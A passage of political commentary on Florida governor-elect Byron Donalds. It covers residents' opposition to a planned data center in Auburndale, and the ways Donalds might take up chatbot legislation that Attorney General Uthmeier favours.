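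The promise on data centers will probably test Donalds before any chatbot bill does. Commander (2026), in *Byron Donalds may soon face first big test as Florida governor*, reported that residents of Auburndale, in Polk County, raised concerns on 16 November about a planned data center's noise, water and electricity use, and closeness to homes and schools. James Fishback, who lost to Donalds in the Republican primary, called on him to use his full regulatory authority to stop the project. Aubrey Jewett, a political scientist at the University of Central Florida, thought the turnout of hundreds was a good sign that most residents opposed it.

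If Donalds sides with the residents, he will show he is willing to disappoint AI investors over a local complaint. That would be mildly encouraging for Uthmeier, but a fight over water and noise doesn't raise the difficult questions about intent and free speech that a chatbot bill would.

Besides signing or vetoing bills, Donalds as governor could call a special session and name AI among its subjects, as DeSantis did in April, or ask for a chatbot law in his first address to the Legislature. He and the lieutenant governor-elect, Bryan Avila, have named the chairs of their transition team's policy committees, which will help shape the new administration's priorities, according to North Fort Myers Neighbor's *Transition team committee chairs named* (2026). Uthmeier could make his case to those committees before Donalds takes office.
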